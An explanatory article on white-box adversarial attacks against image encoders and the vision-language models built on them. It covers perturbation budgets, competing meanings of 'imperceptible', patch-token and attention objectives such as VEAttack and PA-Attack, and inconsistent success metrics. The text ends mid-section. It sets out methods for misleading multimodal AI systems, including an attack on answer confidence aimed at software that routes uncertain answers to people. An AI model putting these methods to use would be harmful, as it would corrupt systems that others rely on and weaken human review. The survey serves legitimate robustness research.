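# White-box adversarial attacks on image encoders: attack success against visible change

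## Image encoders, small perturbations and the meaning of stealth

An adversarial attack on an image encoder changes a picture's pixels slightly so that the encoder's output changes a lot. An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Other software uses the embedding to label the picture, find similar ones or answer questions about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can use them to calculate which pixel changes move the embedding furthest.

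Researchers publish these attacks mainly to find out how fragile encoders are. A typical paper reports how often the attack reached its goal and how much it changed the image. Readers need both figures, because almost any attack succeeds if it can change the image without limit. The amount of change is harder to interpret. Many authors call their changes "imperceptible", which can mean at least five different things, and often do so without testing whether people can see them.

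### From pixels to an embedding

Most current encoders follow the design of the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word.

One example is CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. A common version, ViT-L/14, divides a 224 × 224 picture into 16 × 16 = 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A learned matrix converts these values into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The network then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, because the rest of the design has almost no built-in information about which patches are neighbours. The vectors then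 pass through 24 layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between all the patches, and a small network processes each vector separately. The final layer produces 256 vectors called patch tokens. Each one still corresponds to one small square of the picture but also carries information from the rest of it.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence of patch vectors. It passes through the layers with them, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

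Not every encoder has exactly these parts. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, also has register tokens, extra vectors that store image-level statistics and keep artifacts out of the patch tokens (*Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*, 2025). Google's SigLIP 2 uses attention pooling, a small layer that computes the summary vector as a weighted mix of the patch vectors (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, list encoders whose vectors range from 384 numbers in the smallest DINOv2 model to 1,536 in the largest.

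Software usually compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. CLIP and SigLIP place captions in the same space as images, so a program can label a photo by finding the closest of several captions. Labelling and search of this kind use the summary vector, but vision-language models (chatbots that accept images) typically use the patch tokens instead, as Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VEAttack*. An attack that changes one of these outputs may therefore do less damage to a system that uses the other.

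### One encoder under many systems

Good encoders are expensive to train. Tschannen and colleagues trained SigLIP 2 on a dataset of 10 billion images, using up to 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, and then released the weights in four sizes. Most developers download a model like this and build on it. Pulfer and colleagues describe such an encoder as a common backbone for classification, segmentation, depth estimation, retrieval and question answering. For example, in the *DINOv3* (2025) evaluations, the developers froze the encoder and used its patch features for segmentation, depth, tracking and video classification, with only lightweight additions for each task.

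Vision-language models also share encoders. LLaVA, Yi-VL and DeepSeek-VL pair a common vision backbone such as CLIP with different language models (Mei, Wang and colleagues, *PA-Attack*, 2026). Google's Gemma 3 and T5Gemma 2 models use the same SigLIP encoder of about 417 million parameters (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen model share an encoder that makes up 18% of the small model and 0.9% of the large one (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, 2026). An attacker can therefore do all the calculation needed to mislead the large model on less than 1% of it, and can reuse the resulting image against the small one.

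White-box access strictly means complete knowledge of a model's architecture and parameters, but the term is ambiguous for a system with several parts. *VEAttack* and *PA-Attack* both describe an attacker who knows the encoder but has no access to the language model behind it. They call this gray-box, while Zini and colleagues call it white-box. The second usage is simpler when the encoder itself is the target. Under it, the attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each colour value. The attacker may know nothing about the rest of the system.

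Changing the tokens does not guarantee a different answer from the system that uses them. In *VEAttack*, Mei and colleagues prove a more limited result for systems where the connector between encoder and language model is a single matrix whose smallest singular value, σ, is above zero (roughly, a matrix that flattens no direction completely). In these systems, a change of size Δ in the patch tokens reaches the language model with a size of at least σΔ. The proof does not cover what the language model then does with that change, and it does not apply to every system. Gemma 3, for example, encodes an 896 × 896 image as 4,096 patch vectors and averages them in blocks of 16 down to 256 tokens, which removes any changes that cancel within a block. The shared encoder is a shared weak point, but experiments on each system are needed to measure how weak it is.

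### Small perturbations and the 1/255 scale

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image classifiers mislabel photos by altering them by amounts they called "hardly perceptible". They named the altered images adversarial examples and found that many also fooled networks they had trained separately. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that these errors occur mostly because the effects of many small changes add up. They used this idea to develop the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every colour value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error.

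Their argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of n colour values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum increases by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the sum grows with n, while no single value changes by more than ε. A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 colour values. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Real encoders are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

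The perturbation δ is the change the attacker adds to a clean image x to produce the attacked image x + δ. The budget ε is the most the attacker may change any one colour value, so |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. The usual way to find a good δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and, after each step, brings any δ that exceeds the budget back within it.

Ordinary image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. The smallest change is therefore one level, or 1/255 of the full range, and finer changes are lost to rounding when the file is saved. Pulfer and colleagues allow for this by saving each attacked picture as a PNG file and loading it again before measuring anything, which seems the right practice.

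Perturbation budgets are easy to misread because papers report them in different units. The same budget may appear as 8/255, 8 or 0.031. Zini and colleagues describe ε = 0.05 as a small perturbation, which is about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale; their largest budget, 0.20, is 51. Rescaling inside the network can also mislead readers. The best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses ε = 0.007, which looks like nearly two levels but is one, because GoogLeNet, the network under attack, converts pixel values to a different range.

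A 224 × 224 photo that includes a stretch of plain grey wall, where every colour value is 128, is enough to illustrate the scale of small perturbations.

| Budget (levels) | Allowed range for a value of 128 | Share of the full range | Largest gap between two pixels that started equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 127 to 129 | 0.4% | 2 levels |
| 8 | 120 to 136 | 3.1% | 16 levels |
| 32 | 96 to 160 | 12.5% | 64 levels |

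At 32 levels, two neighbouring points on the wall can end up differing by a quarter of the range from black to white. At 1 level the wall looks almost exactly as it did, but the attacker still has three choices for nearly every colour value, so the number of possible pictures has over 70,000 digits. The budget is a maximum, and an attack may leave much of it unused. Published budgets mostly fall between the extremes of the table. *VEAttack* uses 2 and 4 levels, Pulfer and colleagues use 8, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not have the target's weights, often use 16.

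Throughout this research, a larger allowed change, or budget, makes an attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to be noticed by a human observer, as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) put it for the fast gradient sign method. A budget of 8 permits every picture that a budget of 1 permits and many more, so the best possible attack cannot get worse as the budget grows, although a particular algorithm can if it searches badly. Visibility only tends to rise with the budget, because it also depends on the image. Eight levels of noise may go unnoticed in a photo of gravel, while four levels may be visible in a clear sky.

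### Five meanings of stealth

Some authors call an attack stealthy when its norm, the overall size of δ, is small. Others mean that the attacked image is close to the original on a metric such as PSNR (based on average squared pixel error), SSIM (which compares local brightness, contrast and structure) or LPIPS (which compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images). Two other meanings involve human observers, and a fifth involves machine detectors.

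| Claim | Who or what judges | Does the judge have the clean image? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small norm | Arithmetic on the pixels | Yes |
| Low metric distance | A formula or a neural network | Yes |
| Missed when shown alone | A person | No |
| Missed beside the original | A person | Yes |
| Missed by a detector | A program | Usually no |

None of these claims implies the next. A small norm is by far the most common claim, partly out of habit. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that pixel norms match human vision well.

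A small norm does not guarantee a small distance under a perceptual metric. *R-LPIPS* (2023) searched for perturbations of at most 0.05, about 13 levels, that maximize the LPIPS distance, and found many. LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can manipulate its output too. Conversely, a slight rotation of a picture produces a large pixel norm, though people can barely tell the two versions apart, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes.

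A low metric distance is also a poor guide to what a person will notice. Brightening an 8 × 8 square in the middle of a blue sky by 100 levels gives an average squared error of about 13 over a 224 × 224 picture, while shifting every value up or down by 8 levels gives 64. The metric therefore rates the picture with the obvious square as five times closer to the original. More sophisticated metrics can also disagree with people. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes small perturbations that change which of two images a metric rates as closer to a third, without changing people's judgement. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) examined attacks that recolour or regenerate parts of an image and so have no pixel budget. Many earlier papers on such attacks had relied on automated metrics or had not assessed visibility. In ratings from 346 people, all six attacks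 tested failed to pass as unmodified.

Their criterion applies to an image viewed on its own. An attack passes if people's average rating of how modified its images look stays within a set tolerance of their average rating for real photos. That is a reasonable test for a content moderator, who sees only the upload, but it is too weak for a photographer comparing a copy with her own file. A change that people miss in a single image may be obvious in a pair, just as a wall repainted from cream to pale green looks natural until the cream version appears next to it.

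Some studies do not fit clearly into either type of test. *IAP* (2025), a paper on attacks confined to a small region of the image, used a side-by-side test in which 28 people with a machine-learning background judged pairs of clean and attacked images. In the study in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged images one at a time, at budgets from 1 to 8 levels. But each participant's set included the clean version of a picture and four attacked versions of it, so participants saw the original, though never alongside an attacked version. They had also seen an example of a heavily perturbed image beforehand. Instructions matter too. In one of the two studies in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), the researchers told participants that exactly half of the images were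 perturbed, which someone scrolling through a website would not know. Sen and colleagues let participants go back to the original at any time, and list this as a limitation because a real inspector may have nothing to compare with.

Finally, software may detect a change that a careful person comparing both images would miss. A program with both files can flag a single colour value that is off by one, but more useful detectors work without the original. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compute the similarity between an image's CLIP embedding and ten phrases such as "An image with noise", then combine the results into one score, using 200 clean images as a reference. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is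 perfect. On attacks against one standard classifier, the detector reached 98% for PGD with a budget of 8 levels. Krakover and colleagues describe such changes as often visually imperceptible, but they did not test this with observers. The detector reached only 77% to 79% against two older methods, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which keep the total change small instead of capping each value. Perturbations from these two methods tend to follow the edges of objects, while PGD's look more like random noise, and the team attributes the gap to the sensitivity of CLIP's embeddings to added noise.

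## What the attack optimises: moving the image's embedding

The budget limits the size of the change, but a huge number of perturbations fit within it. To choose among them, the attacker maximises or minimises a quantity called the objective. Attacks on image encoders compute the objective from the embedding alone.

### Pushing away and pulling towards

Let f be the encoder, with x, δ and ε as before. In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the new embedding as unlike the clean one as possible:

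minimize cos(f(x + δ), f(x)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a destination t and pulls the embedding towards it:

maximize cos(f(x + δ), t), under the same limit.

The target can be the embedding of another picture, which works for any encoder, or of a sentence if the encoder shares an embedding space with a text encoder, as CLIP and SigLIP do. Attacks commonly compare embeddings by cosine similarity, but Zini and colleagues use mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding numbers in two embeddings. They minimise it to move the image's embedding towards that of a target picture, and maximise it to move the embedding away from that of the source.

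The untargeted version cannot start gradient descent from δ = 0. The two embeddings are identical there, so their cosine is at its maximum and the gradient is zero. Zini and colleagues therefore add random noise, far smaller than one colour level, before the first step.

Moving an image's embedding away from its clean position is much easier than moving it towards a particular target, because many directions lead away and only a few lead to the target. At a budget of about 13 levels, the untargeted attack of Zini and colleagues changed the meaning of the model's description for 93% to 99.8% of images, depending on which of four vision-language models they tested. With randomly chosen target pictures, the description matched the target for only 2% to 41% of images.

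Neither formula contains a label, a caption or a question, which an attacker would need to target one task directly. To ruin a chatbot's captions, for example, the attacker would lower the probability of the correct caption, which requires knowing that caption and computing gradients through the whole language model. In the untargeted embedding attack, the reference is f(x), which the attacker can compute from the image. The attacker can leave the downstream model out of the calculation because that model receives the image only through the encoder.

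This argument depends on the system using the same encoder weights as the attacker. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 weights and then tested them on fine-tuned copies. Classification accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the original encoder, 10.4% after LoRA, and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Full fine-tuning therefore mostly defeats this attack, but few developers do it for a large shared model.

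The perturbation also has to reach the encoder largely intact. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (*Dithering Defense*, 2026) attacked DINOv2 with the untargeted cosine objective at a budget of 3 levels, which reduced its image-retrieval score from 84.5 to 0.5. Blurring the attacked images before encoding them brought the score back to 81.6. The attack did not account for blurring, so blur would probably work less well against an attacker who expected it.

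### Patch tokens against the class token

An attacker can move two outputs of a Vision Transformer, the class token and the patch tokens. Earlier attacks on CLIP, such as AttackVLM-ii, moved the class token. VEAttack, by Mei and colleagues, instead minimizes the cosine similarity between the patch tokens of the clean and attacked images. Chatbots such as LLaVA read the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token harms them only as a side effect.

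Mei and colleagues estimate, using a simplified encoder with one attention layer, that the attack moves the patch tokens by at most about 0.19 of the distance it moves the class token. They assume the class token attends equally to all 257 tokens (256 patches and itself), so each patch contributes about 1/257 of the result. A push on the class token passes back to each patch in roughly that proportion. After the effect runs forward again, each patch token has moved by at most about 3/257 of the class token's distance. The 256 small movements combine as the square root of a sum of squares, which multiplies that figure by 16 and gives 16 × 3/257 ≈ 0.19.

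The 3 in this calculation assumes that one of the layer's matrices stretches vectors by a factor of at most 1. Mei and colleagues measured 1.23 for the last layer of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, which turns the 3 into about 4 and the 0.19 into about 0.25, but the conclusion still holds. The assumption of equal attention is a bigger problem, because real encoders attend unevenly, and a later attack from the same group relies on that unevenness. The last step of the proof also compares lower bounds on two changes, which does not determine the ratio between the changes. The proof sketches why the effect is plausible, but the experiments are better evidence.

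The main measure in those experiments is CIDEr, which scores a generated caption by comparing it with several that people wrote for the same picture. It counts the runs of one to four words in each caption, gives more weight to runs that are rare across the whole collection, and measures how well the weighted counts match. Matching "fire hydrant" therefore raises the score far more than matching "on a". Good captions often score above 100, since CIDEr is not a percentage. Some papers report it on a scale 100 times smaller.

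Mei and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on captioning everyday photos from COCO and answering questions about images from VQAv2. Lower scores mean a more damaging attack.

| What the attack moves | Distance measure | CIDEr, 2 levels | CIDEr, 4 levels | VQAv2 accuracy, 2 levels | VQAv2 accuracy, 4 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (clean images) | – | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
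| Class token | Cosine | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| Class and patch tokens | Cosine | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| Patch tokens | Cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9% | 38.4% |
| Patch tokens | Euclidean | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Patch tokens | K–L divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4% | 33.2% |

At 2 levels, moving only the patch tokens leaves a CIDEr score of 10.8, compared with 43.6 for moving only the class token. Moving both is less effective than moving the patch tokens alone, presumably because part of the small budget goes to moving the class token, which LLaVA never uses.

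The distance measure matters about as much as the choice of token. Attacking the patch tokens with Euclidean (straight-line) distance leaves a score of 46.9, slightly worse for the attacker than attacking the wrong token with cosine similarity. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance concentrates the change in a few dimensions to which the next layer may barely respond. Another likely reason is that a vector can move a long way in Euclidean distance by getting longer, while cosine similarity registers only a change of direction. They did not test either explanation. At 4 levels on VQAv2, K–L divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, was more effective than cosine similarity, leaving accuracy at 33.2% against 38.4%. All of these figures come from a single chatbot.

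### What survives the projection

The patch tokens still have to pass through the connector to the language model. VEAttack gives a lower bound, σΔ, on how much of the change to them survives this step. For example, a connector that turns (a, b) into (2a, 0.5b, 0) has singular values 2 and 0.5, the factors by which it stretches its two main directions. Here σ is the smaller value, 0.5.

- A change of (3, 4) has size 5. It comes out as (6, 2, 0), which has size 6.3.
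- A change of (0, 5) also has size 5. It comes out as (0, 2.5, 0), which has size 2.5, or exactly 0.5 × 5.

If σ is 0.5, a change of size 5 comes out with a size of at least 2.5. Mei and colleagues measured σ at about 0.597 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of size 100 would come out with a size of at least about 59.7.

The guarantee needs the connector to have at least as many outputs as inputs. LLaVA's meets this condition, going from 1,024 numbers per token to 4,096. A connector that narrowed the vectors would map some directions to zero, and the bound would be zero. The guarantee also assumes that the connector is a single matrix. This is a problem for the 0.597 figure, because LLaVA-1.5's connector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, and the smallest singular value of one matrix does not bound the whole connector. The theorem also takes Δ as given, so it does not show how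 large a Δ an attack can achieve within a given budget.

Even where σ is above zero, the connector can greatly weaken some directions. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, avoids this problem by attacking the connector's output, so that the optimization does not target directions that the connector removes. The attacker must then know the connector as well as the encoder.

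### One perturbation, many tasks

Attacking the embedding is somewhat less precise than attacking the downstream task, because the attacker no longer optimizes directly for the downstream system's errors. To measure the difference, Pulfer and colleagues trained two small models on top of DINOv2, one for classification and one for segmentation, which labels every region of a picture. They then compared attacks on the features with attacks on each task's own loss, scaling every attack to the same average pixel error, a PSNR of 40 dB. The results below are for the smallest DINOv2 model. The segmentation score is mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes.

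| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Classification loss | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation loss | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |

Attacks transfer much better from classification to segmentation than from segmentation to classification. The classification attack lowered the segmentation score by 61.6 points, 85% of the drop caused by the dedicated segmentation attack. The segmentation attack lowered classification accuracy by 55.7 points, 58% of the drop caused by the dedicated classification attack, and the classifier still got two in five images right. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks transfer poorly, but their figures support this only for transfer from segmentation to classification. The classification attack harmed segmentation about as much as an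 attack on the class token did.

Only the patch-token attack does well on every task. It nearly matched the specialised attack on each one, and on the next larger DINOv2 model it beat the segmentation attack at segmentation, leaving 7.5% against 8.9%. This fits the VEAttack result on a quite different encoder, which considerably strengthens the case for patch tokens.

Pulfer and colleagues also subtract the average embedding of a set of training images before computing cosine similarity. They do this because some encoders place all their embeddings far from the origin, so any two images have a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting an average embedding of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The correction helped the attack slightly, cutting the accuracy of one encoder, MAE, to 6.2% rather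 than 9.2% and changing the accuracy of the other three by half a point or less.

The choice of layer mattered much more. Attacking the patch tokens at the last of 12 layers reduced accuracy to 0.1%, while attacking them at layer 5 reduced it only to 72.6%. Oddly, attacking layer 3 reduced it to 18.7%, and Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why.

On chatbots, the embedding objective compares less favourably with task-specific attacks. Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with APGD, a standard attack that uses gradients from the whole system and the correct answers. APGD images made to spoil captions lowered the CIDEr score to 13.1, but VQAv2 accuracy only to 45.9%. Those made to spoil VQAv2 answers lowered accuracy to 25.3%, but left the caption score at 58.5. A single VEAttack image, used for both tasks, gave a caption score of 7.1 and VQAv2 accuracy of 38.4%. VEAttack therefore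 beat both versions of APGD at captions but lost to the question-specific version at questions. A stronger attack that combines several task-specific attempts beat VEAttack at both. It lowered the caption score to 3.1 and accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, to 0%, compared with 10.1% for VEAttack. Mei and colleagues estimate that this stronger attack would take 41.9 hours on the full caption set, against 8.5 for VEAttack.

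So an attacker who knows the task and has the whole model can do more damage by using both. The embedding attack comes close with less computation, and one image works against many tasks. Using more of the model does not always help. When Mei and colleagues added the language model's internal states to VEAttack's objective at 2 levels, the run took over three hours instead of 52 minutes. The score on COCO rose from 10.8 to 12.3, which is slightly worse for the attacker, while the score on Flickr30k, another caption collection, fell from 10.7 to 10.1, which is slightly better.

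Attacks degrade question answering less than captioning, partly because the language model can answer some questions without the image. Mei and colleagues give an example in the supplement to PA-Attack, their follow-up to VEAttack. Asked the colour of the zebras in an attacked image, LLaVA still answered black and white, which the language model could infer from the word "zebras" alone. A drop in VQA accuracy therefore understates how much visual information the attack has destroyed.

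### Attention as a target

An attacker who has the model's weights can target anything the network computes, not only its output. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, targeted attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. For each patch, their loss multiplies the attention weights from the clean image by those from the attacked image and adds up the products. The attacker minimises the total.

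Suppose a patch originally attends to three others with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each original weight by its new weight and adding the results gives 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 if nothing changes. If the attack reverses the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the sum falls to 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18. Because the weights are never negative and always add to 1, the attack can lower the sum only by moving attention towards patches that originally had lower weights.

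Silva and colleagues compared this loss with an embedding loss and with a combination of the two. (Their printed formula for the combination adds the embedding distance to a total that the attack minimizes, which would pull the embedding back towards the clean one. The distance needs a minus sign.)

| Task and budget | Clean | Attention loss | Embedding loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misclassified images, ViT-B/16, 2 levels (higher is worse) | – | 86.4% | 97.9% |
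| Correct caption missing from top ten, CLIP, 2 levels (higher is worse) | – | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Caption CIDEr, BLIP-2, 8 levels (lower is worse) | 129.1 | 7.9 | 19.4 |
| Segmentation score, small DINOv2, 8 levels (lower is worse) | 42.0% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Depth error, small DINOv2, 8 levels (higher is worse) | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 |

They read this as a split between tasks. The embedding loss does more damage to classification and retrieval, which depend on the overall meaning of the picture, while the attention loss does more damage to captioning, segmentation and depth, which depend on where things are. The pattern is consistent, but some of the evidence for the spatial tasks is weak, because at 8 levels both losses had already destroyed segmentation and the depth gap on the small model was only 0.06. The depth gap was wider on the larger DINOv2 model, with errors of 1.35 and 1.07. The combined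 loss came close to the better of the two on every task in the table, so an attacker who does not know the task has little reason to pick just one. Knowing the task still helped with depth, where an attack designed for it raised the error to 2.60.

### Prototypes and attention weights

VEAttack tells the optimizer where not to be and leaves open where to go. Mei and colleagues found that, as a result, the change concentrates on a few patch tokens, and details elsewhere in the picture may survive. An attacked image might get the wrong caption and still yield correct answers about a man in the background. PA-Attack, their 2026 method, adds a destination. It maximizes the average over all patch tokens of

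−cos(vⱼ, v′ⱼ) + λ·cos(v′ⱼ, pⱼ),

where vⱼ and v′ⱼ are the clean and attacked versions of token j, pⱼ is the matching token of a prototype, and λ is 1. A prototype is an average of the features of many images. The team encodes 3,000 photos, sorts them into 20 clusters and averages each cluster, then picks the prototype least similar to the image under attack. The objective is thus a mixture of untargeted and targeted, though the attacker does not care what the prototype depicts.

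PA-Attack also gives more weight to patch tokens that the class token attends to strongly in the encoder's middle layer. It does this because LLaVA keeps much of its performance when half of its patch tokens are masked, which suggests that many are redundant. The attack shifts attention, so it recalculates the weights after 50 steps and then runs for another 100.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2 levels, PA-Attack lowered the CIDEr score on COCO to 6.1 and VQAv2 accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 10.8 and 42.9% for VEAttack. VEAttack ran for only 100 steps, so part of the gain comes from PA-Attack's extra steps. Ablations at 4 levels separate the effect of the extra steps from that of PA-Attack's other changes, using the share of the clean score that the attack removes. On TextVQA, VEAttack's objective removed 72.8% in 100 steps and 77.9% in 150, while the full PA-Attack removed 86.3% in 150, so the extra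 steps account for over a third of the improvement. On VQAv2, the three figures were 48.4%, 48.8% and 56.4%, so the extra steps account for very little.

The prototype contributes more to the attack's success than the attention weights do. Adding it alone at 100 steps improved the attack on all four datasets, by 1.7 to 3.8 points. Attention weighting alone helped on two datasets and slightly hurt on the other two, and was useful mainly in combination with the prototype and the recalculated weights.

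The clustering seems to matter less than having some distant target. Pulling towards the average of all the guidance images removed 81.8% of the clean score on average over three datasets, against 82.9% for the farthest prototype and 78.1% with no guidance. Pulling towards the single most similar image removed only 61.4%, less than with no guidance, as one would expect when half of the objective pulls the embedding back towards where it started. Prototypes built from scanned documents worked almost as well as those built from photos.

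VEAttack and PA-Attack do much less damage to newer chatbots. On Qwen3-VL-8B, with 300 steps and a budget of 8 levels, accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, fell from 73.3% to 58.2% under VEAttack and 57.0% under PA-Attack. On LLaVA-1.5, a budget of 2 levels removed over 40% of the VQAv2 score. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose, but results on LLaVA-1.5 are probably a poor guide to how well an encoder attack will work on a current model.

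## What counts as success against an encoder

Papers on encoder attacks use "success" for at least three results. The embedding may move where the attacker wanted, a system that uses the encoder may give a wrong answer, or unrelated models may also recognise the attacker's target in the picture. An attack can achieve one of these without the others, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which result was measured.

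*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) attacked ImageBind, an encoder that places pictures, sounds and text in one space, by pulling each photo's embedding towards the text of a randomly chosen label. At a budget of 16 levels, the cosine similarity between attacked photos and their target labels averaged 0.96, compared with 0.29 between real photos and their correct labels. ImageBind matched every attacked photo to its target, although it labels 67% of untouched photos correctly. An ordinary image classifier that played no part in the attack chose the target for none of the photos and still gave the original label for 77% of them, down from 85% before the attack. But when the researchers passed the attacked embeddings to an image generator, the same classifier found the target in 64% of the generated pictures.

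The attack worked on ImageBind and on a generator that uses its embeddings, but failed completely on a model that processes the pixels independently of ImageBind.

### Wrong answers depend on the question and the judge

Even when researchers measure a downstream system's answers, the success rate depends on the questions they ask. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL by pulling each visual token that the language model receives towards the matching token of a target photo. They then asked the model, in separate conversations, what the main object was, whether the target was present and whether the original was present. They counted an attack as a complete replacement only if the model named the target, said it was present and said the original was not.

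| Budget (levels) | Model confirms the target | Complete replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

At 4 levels, the success rate on the same images is 81% or 38%, depending on what counts as success. Even a complete replacement can keep parts of the original. In one case, a photo of a dog, attacked to make the encoder see a cat, was described as a tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photo.

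An attack can also hide the original object without making the model see the target. Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack to aim at a target photo. Between 4 and 16 levels, the share of images for which the model denied the original object rose from 7.5% to 30.9%, but the share for which it named the target stayed below 1%. The attack would therefore count as steadily improving on an untargeted measure and as failing on a targeted one.

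Many papers on targeted attacks instead compare captions. A language model scores, from 0 to 1, how closely the caption of the attacked image matches the caption of the target picture, and any score above a threshold counts as success. The threshold is 0.5 in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and 0.3 in *DarkLLM* (2026). The judge's instructions in *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme but different descriptions. On that scale, a threshold of 0.3 would count an attack as successful even when the two captions share only a general theme.

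The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Shahgir and colleagues had two language models score the same captions of the same attacked images, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. The average success rate was 72.6% with one judge and 82.4% with the other. The judges agreed closely on which captions were better (correlation 0.937), but one scored 0.116 higher on average, which put many more captions above the threshold. The ten-point gap is much larger than the 3.7-point improvement from the paper's proposed method. Success rates from papers with different judges or thresholds are therefore not comparable, even when the papers use the same name for the measure.

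An attack can succeed without changing the model's answer, so a study that counts only changed answers would record no success for it. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked the model's confidence while requiring its answer to stay identical, character for character. Software may use that confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or pass it to a person. The attack lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. Before the attack, a random correct answer had a higher confidence score than a random wrong one about 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Afterwards the figure was 9% or lower.

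### Evidence from outside the attacked model

An attack that maximises cosine similarity to a target will raise that similarity whether or not anything in the picture resembles the target. Presenting the attacked model's own score as proof that the attack planted a concept in the image is therefore circular. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) tests how well this score predicts what an independent model recognises.

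One study attacked six encoders: the original CLIP, SigLIP, and four versions of CLIP (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES) fine-tuned on attacked images to make them more robust. The attack moved each photo's embedding towards the text embedding of an assigned target class and away from that of its true class, at budgets of 4, 16 and 64 levels. The study tested 300 pairs of image and target for each combination of encoder and budget. It used ResNet-50 to judge the results, a convolutional network trained on labelled photos that differs from the attacked encoders in both training method and design.

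For every class, the judge outputs a number called a logit. Yang and Zhou turn the logit z of a class a into a margin over all the other classes c:

mₐ = zₐ − log(average of exp(z꜀) over c ≠ a).

The evidence score is the rise in the target's margin after the attack, minus the average rise for 16 other classes picked at random. If the target's margin rises by 3 and the random classes' margins rise by 0.5 on average, the score is 2.5. The subtraction is needed because a perturbation that merely disrupts the judge's classification raises the margins of many wrong classes at once.

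The reference for a large score comes from blending each photo half and half with a real photo of the target class. The judge's evidence for the target rose steadily with the target-class photo's share of the blend, and the half-and-half blend scored 5.37 units. This reference was fixed before the main attacks were run.

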